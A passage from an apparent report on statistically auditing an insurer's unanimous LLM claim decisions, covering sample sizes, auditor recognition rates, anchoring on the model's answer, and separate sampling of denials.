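or 149 reviews. On average, these would include three errors. Finding three errors does not correct the others, but it may reveal a shared cause, such as last year's policy in the prompt, which the insurer can fix for every claim. A precise estimate takes more work. Measuring a rate of 2% to within about one percentage point requires roughly 750 reviews.

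The calculation assumes the auditor recognises every wrong decision. If the auditor recognises only a share *s* of them, 0.98 in the formula becomes 1 − 0.02*s*. The last two rows use the committees' accuracy on items that Sonnet got wrong.

| Auditor | Wrong decisions recognised | Reviews needed |
|---|---|---|
| Always recognises an error | 100% | 149 |
| Usually recognises an error | 75% | 199 |
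| As accurate as the committees without candidates | 36.7% | 407 |
| As accurate as the committees with candidates | 20.6% | 726 |

The committees judged unusually difficult items, so a trained adjuster should do better than they did. Still, showing the auditor the model's answer could greatly reduce how many errors an audit finds. The insurer should have the auditor decide each claim before seeing the model's decision. It could also mix these claims into the ordinary review queue without marking them, so that reviewers don't treat a unanimous answer as settled.

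Published audits of automated judgments vary widely in size. In *Are LLM Assistants Regulatory Ready?* (2026), a human reviewer agreed with all 50 sampled decisions of a model that graded answers about the EU AI Act. If 2% of such decisions were wrong, a sample of 50 would have a 36% chance of containing no errors. *Bringing analytic rigor to agentic AI for science* (2026) checked 272 randomly chosen verdicts and confirmed 261. The disagreements over the other 11 were only matters of degree, such as whether an item deserved partial credit. At a 2% error rate, a sample of that size would almost certainly include at least one error.

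A single total can also hide a problem in one type of decision. If 10% of the insurer's unanimous decisions are denials, a random sample of 149 will contain about 15 denials. With a 2% error rate among denials, the chance of finding a wrongful one is only about 26%. An insurer that wants the same assurance for denials as for approvals needs to sample 149 of each.
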